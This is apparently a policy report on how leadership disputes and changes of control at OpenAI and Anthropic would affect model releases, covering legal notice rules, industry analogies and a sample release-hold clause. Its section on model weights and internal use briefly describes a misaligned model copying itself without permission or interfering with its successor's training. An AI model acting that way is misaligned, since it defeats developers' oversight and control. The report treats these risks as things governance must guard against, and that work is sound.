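Courts step in after rivals start fighting over a company. A law or contract may also require someone to give notice or get consent before a company passes to a new owner. Such rules usually apply to a change of control, which is a transfer of the power to choose the company's board or direct its business.

Paragraph 19 of OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with the California Attorney General requires the nonprofit to give at least 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control of the company.

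### What California can do in 21 days

The notice must include all the material facts about the deal. The attorney general can hire experts to examine it, at the nonprofit's expense if the costs are reasonable, and can demand further information. An incomplete notice does not count as filed, so a nonprofit that left out how the buyer would pay might have to start again. If a nonprofit sent a complete notice at 6 p.m. on Friday, January 8, 2027, the 21 days would start on Monday, January 11, because notices that arrive after 5 p.m. count from the next business day. The nonprofit could then consent on February 1.

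The memorandum does not give the attorney general an express veto. If the attorney general thought the sale would break OpenAI's commitments, he or she could go to the San Francisco Superior Court and also rely on the office's general duty to protect charitable assets in California. Three weeks is probably long enough to prepare a request for a court order, but it is short for judging so large and complicated a sale.

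Paragraph 19 delays only the nonprofit's consent to the deal, so OpenAI could keep releasing models during the delay unless the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee halted a release. The company could also launch a model early to get a better price from the buyer.

The duty to notify California applies only if the nonprofit wants to consent. If Musk repeated his 2025 bid today, the nonprofit could reject it without giving notice. A fight over seats on the nonprofit's board would not require notice under paragraph 19 either, even though the winners could replace every director of the company. Besides a change of control, the paragraph covers changes to the company's mission, charter amendments that weaken the nonprofit's special Class N shares, and moving either headquarters out of California.

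Delaware obtained a looser promise. Its attorney general is to receive advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The announcement doesn't give a number of days or define "significant". A sudden replacement of most of the nonprofit's directors might qualify, so the promise could cover an internal fight that California's doesn't. But directors who had just seized control of the board could easily argue that filling some seats wasn't a significant change.

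The nonprofit has a stronger power than either attorney general, because it can refuse a sale. Paragraph 7 of the California memorandum requires its prior written approval before the company does any of the following:

- agrees to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in company charters usually covers a merger or a sale of the whole business
- sells material assets
- creates new shares that can vote for directors, with an exception connected to acquisitions
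- issues more Class N shares
- changes its public benefit or its governance guidelines
- changes its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the nonprofit's rights as holder of the Class N shares

These rights last as long as the nonprofit holds Class N shares, and its board decides whether to give them up. They also cover some deals that California might not hear about in advance. For example, if OpenAI sold a large part of its business but kept the same board and owners, the nonprofit would have to approve the sale but would not necessarily owe California 21 days' notice. Publishing a model's weights for free would not be a sale, so the nonprofit could not use paragraph 7 to stop it.

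### Can shareholders remove Anthropic's trust?

Anyone who wanted to take over Anthropic would have to deal with both the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the founders. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, while the founders' single share has enough votes to decide the other three. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not choose any director while the founders voted together. Even if the founders fell out and their share followed the Class A vote, the bidder would win only three seats, one short of a majority.

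Control of the trust itself can change without a sale. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely, and the existing trustees appoint new ones by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. One of the five seats was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus, so three of the four serving trustees could have filled it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. New trustees could not cancel a launch themselves, but they could elect directors who would cancel it.

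Since the trust began, shareholders have had a way to change or remove it without the trustees' consent. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the original rules as Anthropic's outside lawyers, described them in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* in 2023. The trustees could agree on an amendment with the shareholders or, until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also act without the trustees, a route the lawyers called "a kind of failsafe" against them. The required majority would grow over time.

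Some reports put the required majority at 85%. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check by an AI model, found that figure in an earlier version of Anthropic's charter. It applied from November 2025 as one of two alternatives, the other of which depended on a 75% vote involving the founders' shares. Anthropic has since rewritten its charter and created new classes of stock for its listing, so the 85% figure may no longer apply.

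Anthropic's charter from just before the listing makes the older figure even less reliable. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, found no provision in it that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops presumed that any way to dissolve the trust was in the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026.

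Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a new Class E stock that gives employees other than the founders a vote, but only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If that is right, a staff revolt could matter more at Anthropic than it did in 2023 at OpenAI, where employees could only threaten to leave. Anthropic's employees might be able to join the founders and disempower the trust, which elects most of the board. How easily they could do so depends on the current voting threshold, which is uncertain.

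The trust has also had rights to advance notice. Under an older charter, Anthropic had to notify it five calendar days before a transfer of stock carrying half or more of the votes, according to the forum post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*. loops found that the trust was also entitled to notice before Anthropic transferred a sufficiently capable model, which could matter if one side in a dispute tried to move a model to another company. Once notified, the trust could replace the directors it elects, though five days is not long to find new ones. Both accounts predate the listing, which may have changed the notice rights.

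One change of control at Anthropic would require no buyer, vote or consent. Lichtenberg reported that the founders' share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders in it for 90 days. Ordinary Class A shareholders would then elect the three directors the founders used to choose. The trust's share does not expire this way, so the trust would still elect a majority of the board.

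### What AI laws require

Of the three main state laws on frontier AI, only California's SB 53 was in force at the start of December 2026. It requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework that covers their internal governance. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. If a new owner moved release approval from the chief executive to a committee, the public might not learn of it for a month. The developer would not have to publish anything if the owner replaced the chief executive but kept the rules, as long as the framework named only the office.

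New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closest to imposing a duty when ownership changes. As amended in 2026, it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with a new state office, and it appears to require a new one when ownership changes. The state would then know who owned the company, but the change would not need its approval. A dispute between two people claiming to be chief executive would not obviously require a new filing, because the owners would be the same.

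Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day and adds yearly independent audits from 2028. An auditor might well ask who approved the year's releases and could find that the person's authority was in doubt, though possibly not until months after the launch. The law's main duties do not depend on a change of owner or officer.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model reaches the threshold for systemic risk, meaning severe risk on a large scale. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice agree to assign responsibility for these risks within the organisation. They must also reassess their safety framework if they have reason to believe that it is no longer adequate or that they are no longer following it. A dispute that left nobody able to accept a model's risks could require a reassessment. An orderly change of chief executive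 or owner would not, unless it disrupted safety work.

None of these rules requires a government to approve a new owner or chief executive of an AI company, but governments can intervene in some deals under more general laws. Antitrust authorities can challenge a large merger, and the president can block a foreign takeover that threatens American national security after a committee of government departments reviews the deal. These reviews apply to the deal and do not freeze model releases while it is pending.

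Congress is considering stronger rules, but none had become law by December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. Because that approval would apply to the model rather than the company's leadership, it would presumably still stand if the board later removed the chief executive, unless the regulator had made it conditional on who was in charge.

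### Reactors, banks and airlines

Some older industries have dealt with changes of ownership for decades. American rules for nuclear reactors and banks make a buyer wait before taking control, while aviation rules rely more on inspections and updated filings. All three sets of rules let the business keep running, as the California memorandum does.

| Rule | Trigger | Waiting period | Do operations continue? |
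|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's California memorandum | The nonprofit plans to consent to a change of control | At least 21 days | Yes, including model releases |
| Nuclear licence transfers (10 CFR 50.80) | A direct or indirect transfer of control over a reactor's licence | Until the regulator consents in writing, with no fixed limit | Yes, under the existing licence |
| Change in Bank Control Act | Someone plans to acquire control of an insured bank, for example 25% of a class of voting shares | 60 days, which the regulator can shorten or extend | Yes |
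| Airline oversight | A merger, financial distress, or a major change in ownership or management | No fixed period for the extra inspections | Yes, under closer inspection |

The nuclear rule is the strictest. Nobody can transfer a reactor licence, even by buying the owner's parent company, without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's written consent. The buyer must show it has the money and technical ability to run the plant safely, and the review often takes months. The American reactor sales that Hausman studied needed this consent. Safety did not deteriorate after those sales, perhaps partly because the regulator could have refused an unsuitable buyer.

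The reactor can run during the review because the existing owner remains responsible for it. Its operation also depends less on the chief executive than an AI launch does. A senior operator individually licensed by the commission must be in the control room while the reactor is running, and a boardroom dispute does not cancel operators' licences. If a senior operator leaves or permanently moves to other work, the owner must notify the commission within 30 days.

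Banking regulators also review a buyer in advance, but the purchase can go ahead unless they object in time. Under the Change in Bank Control Act, regulators consider the buyer's finances, competence and integrity, and whether the purchase would harm competition. For a year after control changes, the bank must promptly report any new chief executive or director. This requirement is useful because a buyer could otherwise pass the review with an experienced team and replace it the following month without notifying regulators.

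A fight over a bank's board can easily fall outside the 60-day rule. The regulations generally exempt investors who collect other shareholders' votes for a single meeting, so these investors could replace most of the directors without being treated as buyers. Stricter rules apply to a bank in poor condition, which must give 30 days' notice before adding a director or senior executive. Even then, a director whom shareholders elect against management's wishes can start immediately if the regulator receives notice within two business days, which prevents the defeated directors from keeping the winners out for another month.

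Airline rules are a closer match for a company whose leadership changes without a sale. The Department of Transportation treats a new chief executive as a substantial change, along with a bankruptcy filing or a new shareholder with 10% of the votes. The airline must file updated information so the department can judge whether it is still fit to operate. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also inspects airlines more closely when they are merging or short of money, because cost cuts and hurried changes can affect maintenance and training.

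The extra attention can continue long after the deal closes. American Airlines and US Airways merged in December 2013 but did not fly under a single operating certificate until April 2015, after the FAA had approved their combined procedures. Both airlines kept carrying passengers throughout. This approach depends on having enough inspectors. The Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2005 that the FAA was failing to complete many of its planned inspections while airlines were cutting costs and restructuring.

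Airlines must also fill certain safety posts, including a director of safety and a director of maintenance, and tell the FAA within 10 days if one becomes vacant or a new person takes it over. The state AI laws have no clear equivalent. If Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resigned, SB 53 would not require the company to tell California who had taken over.

### Why an internal fight is harder to regulate

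A buyer wants the regulator's permission and has a reason to wait for it. The regulator knows who the buyer is, can examine its finances and record, and can refuse before control changes. In a leadership dispute, both claimants may have worked at the company for years, and the regulator may have no objection to either. If it asked the company who was in charge, each claimant's lawyers could give a different answer.

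Internal disputes also lack a convenient date on which to start the review. A regulator can demand 60 days' notice before a sale closes, but a board could not give the same notice of a plan to remove its chief executive without warning that person. Allegro's directors kept their plan from Eldon Klaassen for that reason. A rule for internal disputes would therefore have to take effect after the removal, when the confusion had already begun.

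Regulators in these industries can tolerate the confusion partly because they have already limited what the business may do. A reactor's owner needs approval before making changes that would break the terms of its licence, and an airline can't add a new type of aircraft without the FAA's permission. These limits bind whoever wins control, so a business that carries on during the dispute is mostly doing things the regulator has already approved.

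The United States does not license frontier AI companies in this way, so a company allowed to keep operating could make its first release of a model at a new level of risk. A rule copied from banking would check the new owner but not the pending launch. Suppose OpenAI's nonprofit gave California notice of a sale on a Friday, four days before a planned release of open weights. If the attorney general persuaded a court to block the sale three weeks later, the public would already have the model.

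## What rule could a lab adopt before a dispute begins?

A lab would have to adopt a rule for leadership disputes while everyone still agrees who runs it. Once two people claim the same office, neither is likely to accept a rule the other wrote. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar point about stock exchanges, which stop trading at a price level set in advance so that nobody has to choose one in a panic.

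A lab's four main options are to add no special rule, require an extra signature from someone independent, hold releases for a short fixed period, or freeze them until the dispute ends. The comparison of these options and the sample clause below were written for this report and are not any lab's policy. They draw partly on Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan for a supervisor who can stop a release, and on Alaga and Schuett's scheme for pausing after a model fails its tests.

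### Four options

The table applies each option to the earlier example, in which a board removes the chief executive on a Friday and a launch is due on Tuesday.

| Option | What happens on Tuesday | Longest possible delay | Who could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | The launch goes ahead if someone with clear authority approved it earlier. Otherwise staff must choose between the claimants. | None | A claimant who controls the staff and systems |
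| Independent signature | The launch goes ahead if the signatory agrees | As long as the signatory refuses | The signatory, or anyone who can replace the signatory |
| Short automatic hold | The launch waits | The length of the hold, here 14 days | A challenger who would benefit from a short delay |
| Freeze until the dispute ends | The launch waits | Nearly two years in a case like Arm China's | A challenger, who gains from every extra week |

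A lab can do without a special rule while its board is undisputed, because the directors can decide. But without such a rule, a claimant in a dispute could publish a model's weights over the weekend, before a judge can act.

Requiring an independent signature causes almost no delay when the signatory is available and willing to decide. But a signatory under pressure from both sides may prefer not to answer, and the launch would then wait indefinitely. A short hold doesn't require anyone to decide under pressure, but it delays a fully tested model as long as a dangerous one. A freeze protects the public for longest, but it gives an advantage to whoever can prolong the dispute.

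The best rule probably combines the signature with the short hold. The hold would stop a rushed release while the signatory looked at the facts, and the signatory could let a harmless launch through early. If the signatory did nothing, the hold would still expire.

A fourteen-day hold would give a claimant time to ask a court for temporary limits. It is also half as long as the four-week break-even point in the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers. A lab with weaker competition or more dangerous models could reasonably choose a longer hold.

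### What starts the hold and what it covers

An outsider should be able to check from documents whether the rule's trigger has been met. If the trigger were "serious doubt about who leads the company," each side would declare or deny doubt as it suited them. A claimant could start a hold on releases with a sworn statement that identified the disputed vote and explained what was wrong with it. The hold would end after three business days unless a claimant had asked a court to decide who held the office, so a removed executive could not delay a launch for longer without suing.

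Only people who claim the disputed office should be able to start the hold. Any stockholder can file a case under section 225, and Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. If any filing could start the hold, a competitor could stop a launch by buying one share and hiring a lawyer. This limit would also prevent a lone director who had lost a vote from starting the hold.

Either claimant should be able to start the hold, including one the company has locked out of the building. Otherwise an incumbent could prevent it by denying that a dispute exists. Rival claims to board seats should count as a dispute only if those seats could change the result of the board's votes. If one seat is contested and the other six members all vote to approve a launch, the approval isn't in doubt.

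The hold should cover new frontier models, open weights and the removal of safeguards that keep a dangerous capability from the public. To avoid arguments over what counts as a release, a lab could reuse OpenAI's existing test of whether a change makes the earlier risk analysis out of date. An incumbent couldn't then avoid the hold by describing a loosened filter as maintenance. The test would probably exclude wider access to a familiar feature, such as ChatGPT's voice in 2023, so a challenger couldn't use the hold to stop every product update.

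Security fixes, rollbacks and stricter safeguards should go ahead immediately, with a report to the signatory within 24 hours. Waiting for permission would leave a known flaw open while staff tried to reach the signatory. The signatory could order the company to reverse any change that was not a real fix. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the exceptions in a contract between a lab and its evaluators may grow to cover the parts that matter. A short, closed list of exemptions would reduce the same danger in this rule.

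### Who could sign?

Before allowing a hosted model's early release, the signatory would check that someone with undisputed authority had approved the launch before the dispute, that the model and its safeguards were the ones the company had tested, and that the people who monitor the model were still at work. If all three were true, the dispute would have added little risk. The signatory wouldn't decide who was chief executive or repeat the safety tests.

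OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the strongest candidate because it can already halt a release. It is also due to receive outside assessors' findings that the public won't see in full. However, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's restructuring promises, sees early warning signs that the nonprofit isn't exercising enough oversight. If the committee rarely challenges management in normal times, it might not start during a leadership dispute. OpenAI would also need to name an alternate in case the committee members' own seats were in dispute.

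Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer knows the models well but already takes part in ordinary release decisions, so the officer's signature wouldn't add a new check. The winner of the dispute might also be able to dismiss the officer. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the person with the power to stop a model should not report to the chief executive, and that the lab should not be able to dismiss that person. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust already has to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. The Trust could name one of these reviewers in advance as the signatory, and a second in case someone disputed who sat on the Trust.

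In October 2026 Anthropic announced an arrangement for embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab but for another organisation. OpenAI announced one in November. The evaluators can examine models and publish findings, but the terms the parties have described don't give them power to stop a release.

Anthropic gave a team from METR "employee-like access", according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six evaluators can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within set categories and decides what falls within them.

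In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR could still tell readers that this had happened, so they knew how much they were taking on trust.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. But it can take disagreements directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive its unredacted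 findings.

Apollo Research, another of OpenAI's assessors, has more time. Six of its staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

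The other two assessors also have specific tasks, neither of which involves judging whether a launch should go ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this role looks much like contract work.

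A leadership dispute could leave some of these rights unusable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If two people claimed to run OpenAI, Apollo might not know whose confirmation counted. The same uncertainty would affect Transluce's requests for more access. Its direct line to the committee would be more useful, because the committee doesn't depend on either claimant.

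A lab could give an evaluator a contractual power to stop releases, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, but it would also have to stop a claimant from cancelling the contract. Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR isn't independent enough and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges wrote before Anthropic announced the terms, but nothing known about them gives METR such authority. There's also no settled way to pay for this work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). An evaluator who approves a launch may also find it awkward to criticise it later.

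Evaluators would be more useful as witnesses. At Anthropic, METR could plausibly confirm to the signatory that the model being released is the one the company tested. At OpenAI, an assessor would first need a wider remit, which the company should agree to before a dispute, while it is clear who can grant it.

### When the hold ends and what the public learns

The hold should end automatically after 14 days, and neither the claimants nor the signatory should be able to renew it. A claimant could use renewals to turn a short hold into an indefinite freeze, and a nervous signatory would always have a reason to wait another week. Each dispute should allow only one hold, so that a claimant can't start another by swearing a new statement on the fifteenth day.

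Only a court should be able to extend the freeze, after hearing both sides. If neither claimant thinks the danger is serious enough to ask a judge for help, the company shouldn't keep holding back a model on their behalf.

The board should be able to end the hold early if nobody disputes who the directors are. It could call a new meeting, give every director proper notice and vote again on who is chief executive. A second vote would answer a complaint about the first meeting's procedure within days. It would also prevent a chief executive from using the threat of a hold to keep the job, because the directors would know they could lift the hold.

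A lab should publish the names of the signatory and alternate before any dispute. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend a broader public "governance map" showing who holds each power and who can override them. When a hold began, the company would announce which office was in dispute and the latest date the hold could end. Customers could then plan around that date, and an incumbent couldn't quietly extend the hold. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to plan for pauses and avoid promising release dates, which would make a two-week delay less embarrassing.

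After the hold, the company would publish the signatory's decisions and a list of the changes it had exempted, but it shouldn't publish the names of employees who raised concerns. Rosenbacke and colleagues would show those names only to the supervisor, so that a junior employee could object without being punished. A tester who thought a launch was unsafe would need that protection even more when the person who wanted the launch might become the next chief executive.

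### Model weights and internal use

A hold on releases would keep a model from the public, but the company could still use it and a claimant could still copy it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use, often long before release. For example, a hold wouldn't prevent a model that doesn't share its developers' aims from running copies of itself without permission or interfering with the training of its successor.

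A lab could let staff continue using the model internally during a dispute, but keep the monitoring and restrictions as they were the day before the dispute began. A claimant then couldn't turn off the alerts or give the model access to more of the company's systems. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* suggests why a separate rule is necessary. OpenAI applies its risk process to internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

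The weights need protection from both claimants. Alaga and Schuett recommend that a developer work harder to prevent leaks and theft while it pauses a dangerous model, and a leadership dispute adds the risk that a claimant will take a copy. The company could require two people in different departments to approve any transfer of weights, and keep the record where neither claimant could delete it. Two executives who worked for the same claimant would offer much less protection than two people with different managers.

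Anthropic already recommends something similar for the whole industry in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Once models can automate much of AI research, it wants controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use. It also plans to keep central logs of all its own critical development work and use AI to look for concerning insider behaviour. The logs should reveal unusual copying of the weights, but someone would still have to act on the warning. Neither logs nor a hold would restrict Microsoft, which has its own rights to OpenAI's models.

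### A sample clause

A lab could put these parts into a clause like this:

> 1. A hold begins when a claimant gives the signatory a sworn statement identifying the disputed decision and what was wrong with it. The dispute must be between two people who claim to be chief executive, or between rival groups that claim enough board seats to decide its votes.
> 2. During the hold, the company will not release a new frontier model, publish model weights, or make any other change that puts its risk analysis out of date.
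> 3. The signatory may allow a hosted release if someone with undisputed authority approved it before the dispute, the model and safeguards match those the company tested, and the staff who monitor it are at work.
> 4. Security fixes, rollbacks and stricter safeguards may go ahead. The company will report each one to the signatory within 24 hours and reverse any that the signatory finds was not genuine.
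> 5. The hold ends after 14 days, or earlier if the claimants settle, a court decides who holds the office, an undisputed board confirms the chief executive at a properly called meeting, or three business days pass without a claimant going to court. Only a court may extend it. The same dispute cannot start another hold.
> 6. Until the dispute ends, the company needs the signatory's written agreement to copy weights outside its usual systems, loosen controls on internal use, or replace anyone who approves releases. If the hold expires before the dispute ends, the company also needs that agreement to publish weights.
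> 7. The company will announce the hold and its latest end date within one business day. It will publish the signatory's decisions and a list of exempted changes within a week after the hold ends.
> 8. If someone disputes the signatory's position, the named alternate acts instead. No change to this clause takes effect during a dispute.

The clause would be weak if it appeared only in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, because the chief executive makes management's final decision on changes to that document. A claimant might delete the clause and argue that the last paragraph had never been binding. The clause would be safer in the company's bylaws or in a contract with the nonprofit. Lawyers would have to check that it didn't take away authority that Delaware law gives the board.

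The release system should enforce the clause too. During a hold, it could block any launch that lacks the signatory's digital key. The engineer on duty would then not have to choose between two people who both claim to be in charge.

### How it would work in four disputes

Suppose the chief executive contests Friday's removal and gives the signatory a sworn statement on Saturday. The directors could vote again on Monday if nobody disputes who they are and the bylaws allow a meeting at such short notice. The hold would then end in time for Tuesday's launch, and the removal would be harder to challenge.

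If rival groups each claim to be the board, a new vote won't help. The signatory could still allow a hosted launch on Tuesday if the old chief executive had approved it the previous Thursday, before anyone disputed the office, and nothing important had changed. Without that approval, the launch would wait. If a claimant went to court but the judge took no action within the 14 days, the hold would expire on a Saturday, and the company could launch the following Monday, 13 days late.

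In that case the hold would do some harm, because customers would have waited almost two weeks and staff might still have contradictory orders when it ended. The clause would be most valuable if Tuesday's launch were an open-weights release, because the weights would stay inside the company until the dispute ended or the signatory agreed to publish them.

The hold would not start if a leader resigned suddenly and everyone accepted the interim replacement, as at Nvidia. That is the right result as far as authority is concerned, but the clause also wouldn't help if the interim leader understood the model poorly and approved it too quickly. The ordinary safety process would have to catch that mistake.

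A hostile bid, such as Elon Musk's 2025 offer for OpenAI, would not start the hold either. The hold would start if a bidder won a vote to replace the directors and the old board refused to leave. It would then stop the old directors from releasing the weights of the company's best model to make the company less valuable to the bidder. But they could still release the weights a week before the vote, when nobody yet disputed their seats. A lab worried about this could separately require a vote of the full board before any release of open weights.

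A two-year lawsuit could affect releases very differently depending on what it was about. Musk's case against OpenAI challenged the company's structure, not Sam Altman's claim to be chief executive, so the clause would not have delayed any release while the case ran.

If the lawsuit were about who was chief executive, as in the Arm China dispute, the hold would cover only the first two weeks. For the rest of the two years, whoever controlled the company could launch hosted models, even if they later turned out to have had no right to. A longer freeze would prevent this, but the company's models would be badly out of date by the end. Publishing weights would still need the signatory's agreement, which would be a small burden for a lab that rarely publishes them and a heavy one for a company like Stability AI. The clause would also fail if the person in control ignored it and had staff willing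 to help.

### Rehearsing the clause

A lab could find many of the faults in a freeze clause by rehearsing a dispute. It could prepare a harmless test model for launch, then have two people play rival chief executives and send opposite orders on a Friday evening. Staff would have to find the signatory, lock the release system and tell the engineers what they could still change.

The drill should include a real security fix, to check that the lock allows it, and a new capability labelled as a fix, to check that the lock blocks it. Someone should also try to copy the test model's weights to an outside server. In another round, a lawyer could send a threatening letter on behalf of a shareholder who claims no office. The launch should still go ahead, because a system that stops for every letter would be easy to abuse. The lab should also move the system's clock forward 14 days to check that the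 lock opens by itself.

Embedded evaluators could watch the drill and publish the results, including how long the signatory took to respond and whether anyone got around the lock. This would help meet Rosenbacke and colleagues' requirement that someone use or test a stopping power under independent observation. They cite the Swiss bank regulator, which used many of its broad powers over Credit Suisse but not the strongest before the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A drill can show whether the signatory responds on a weekend, though it can't prove that they would stand up to a real chief executive.
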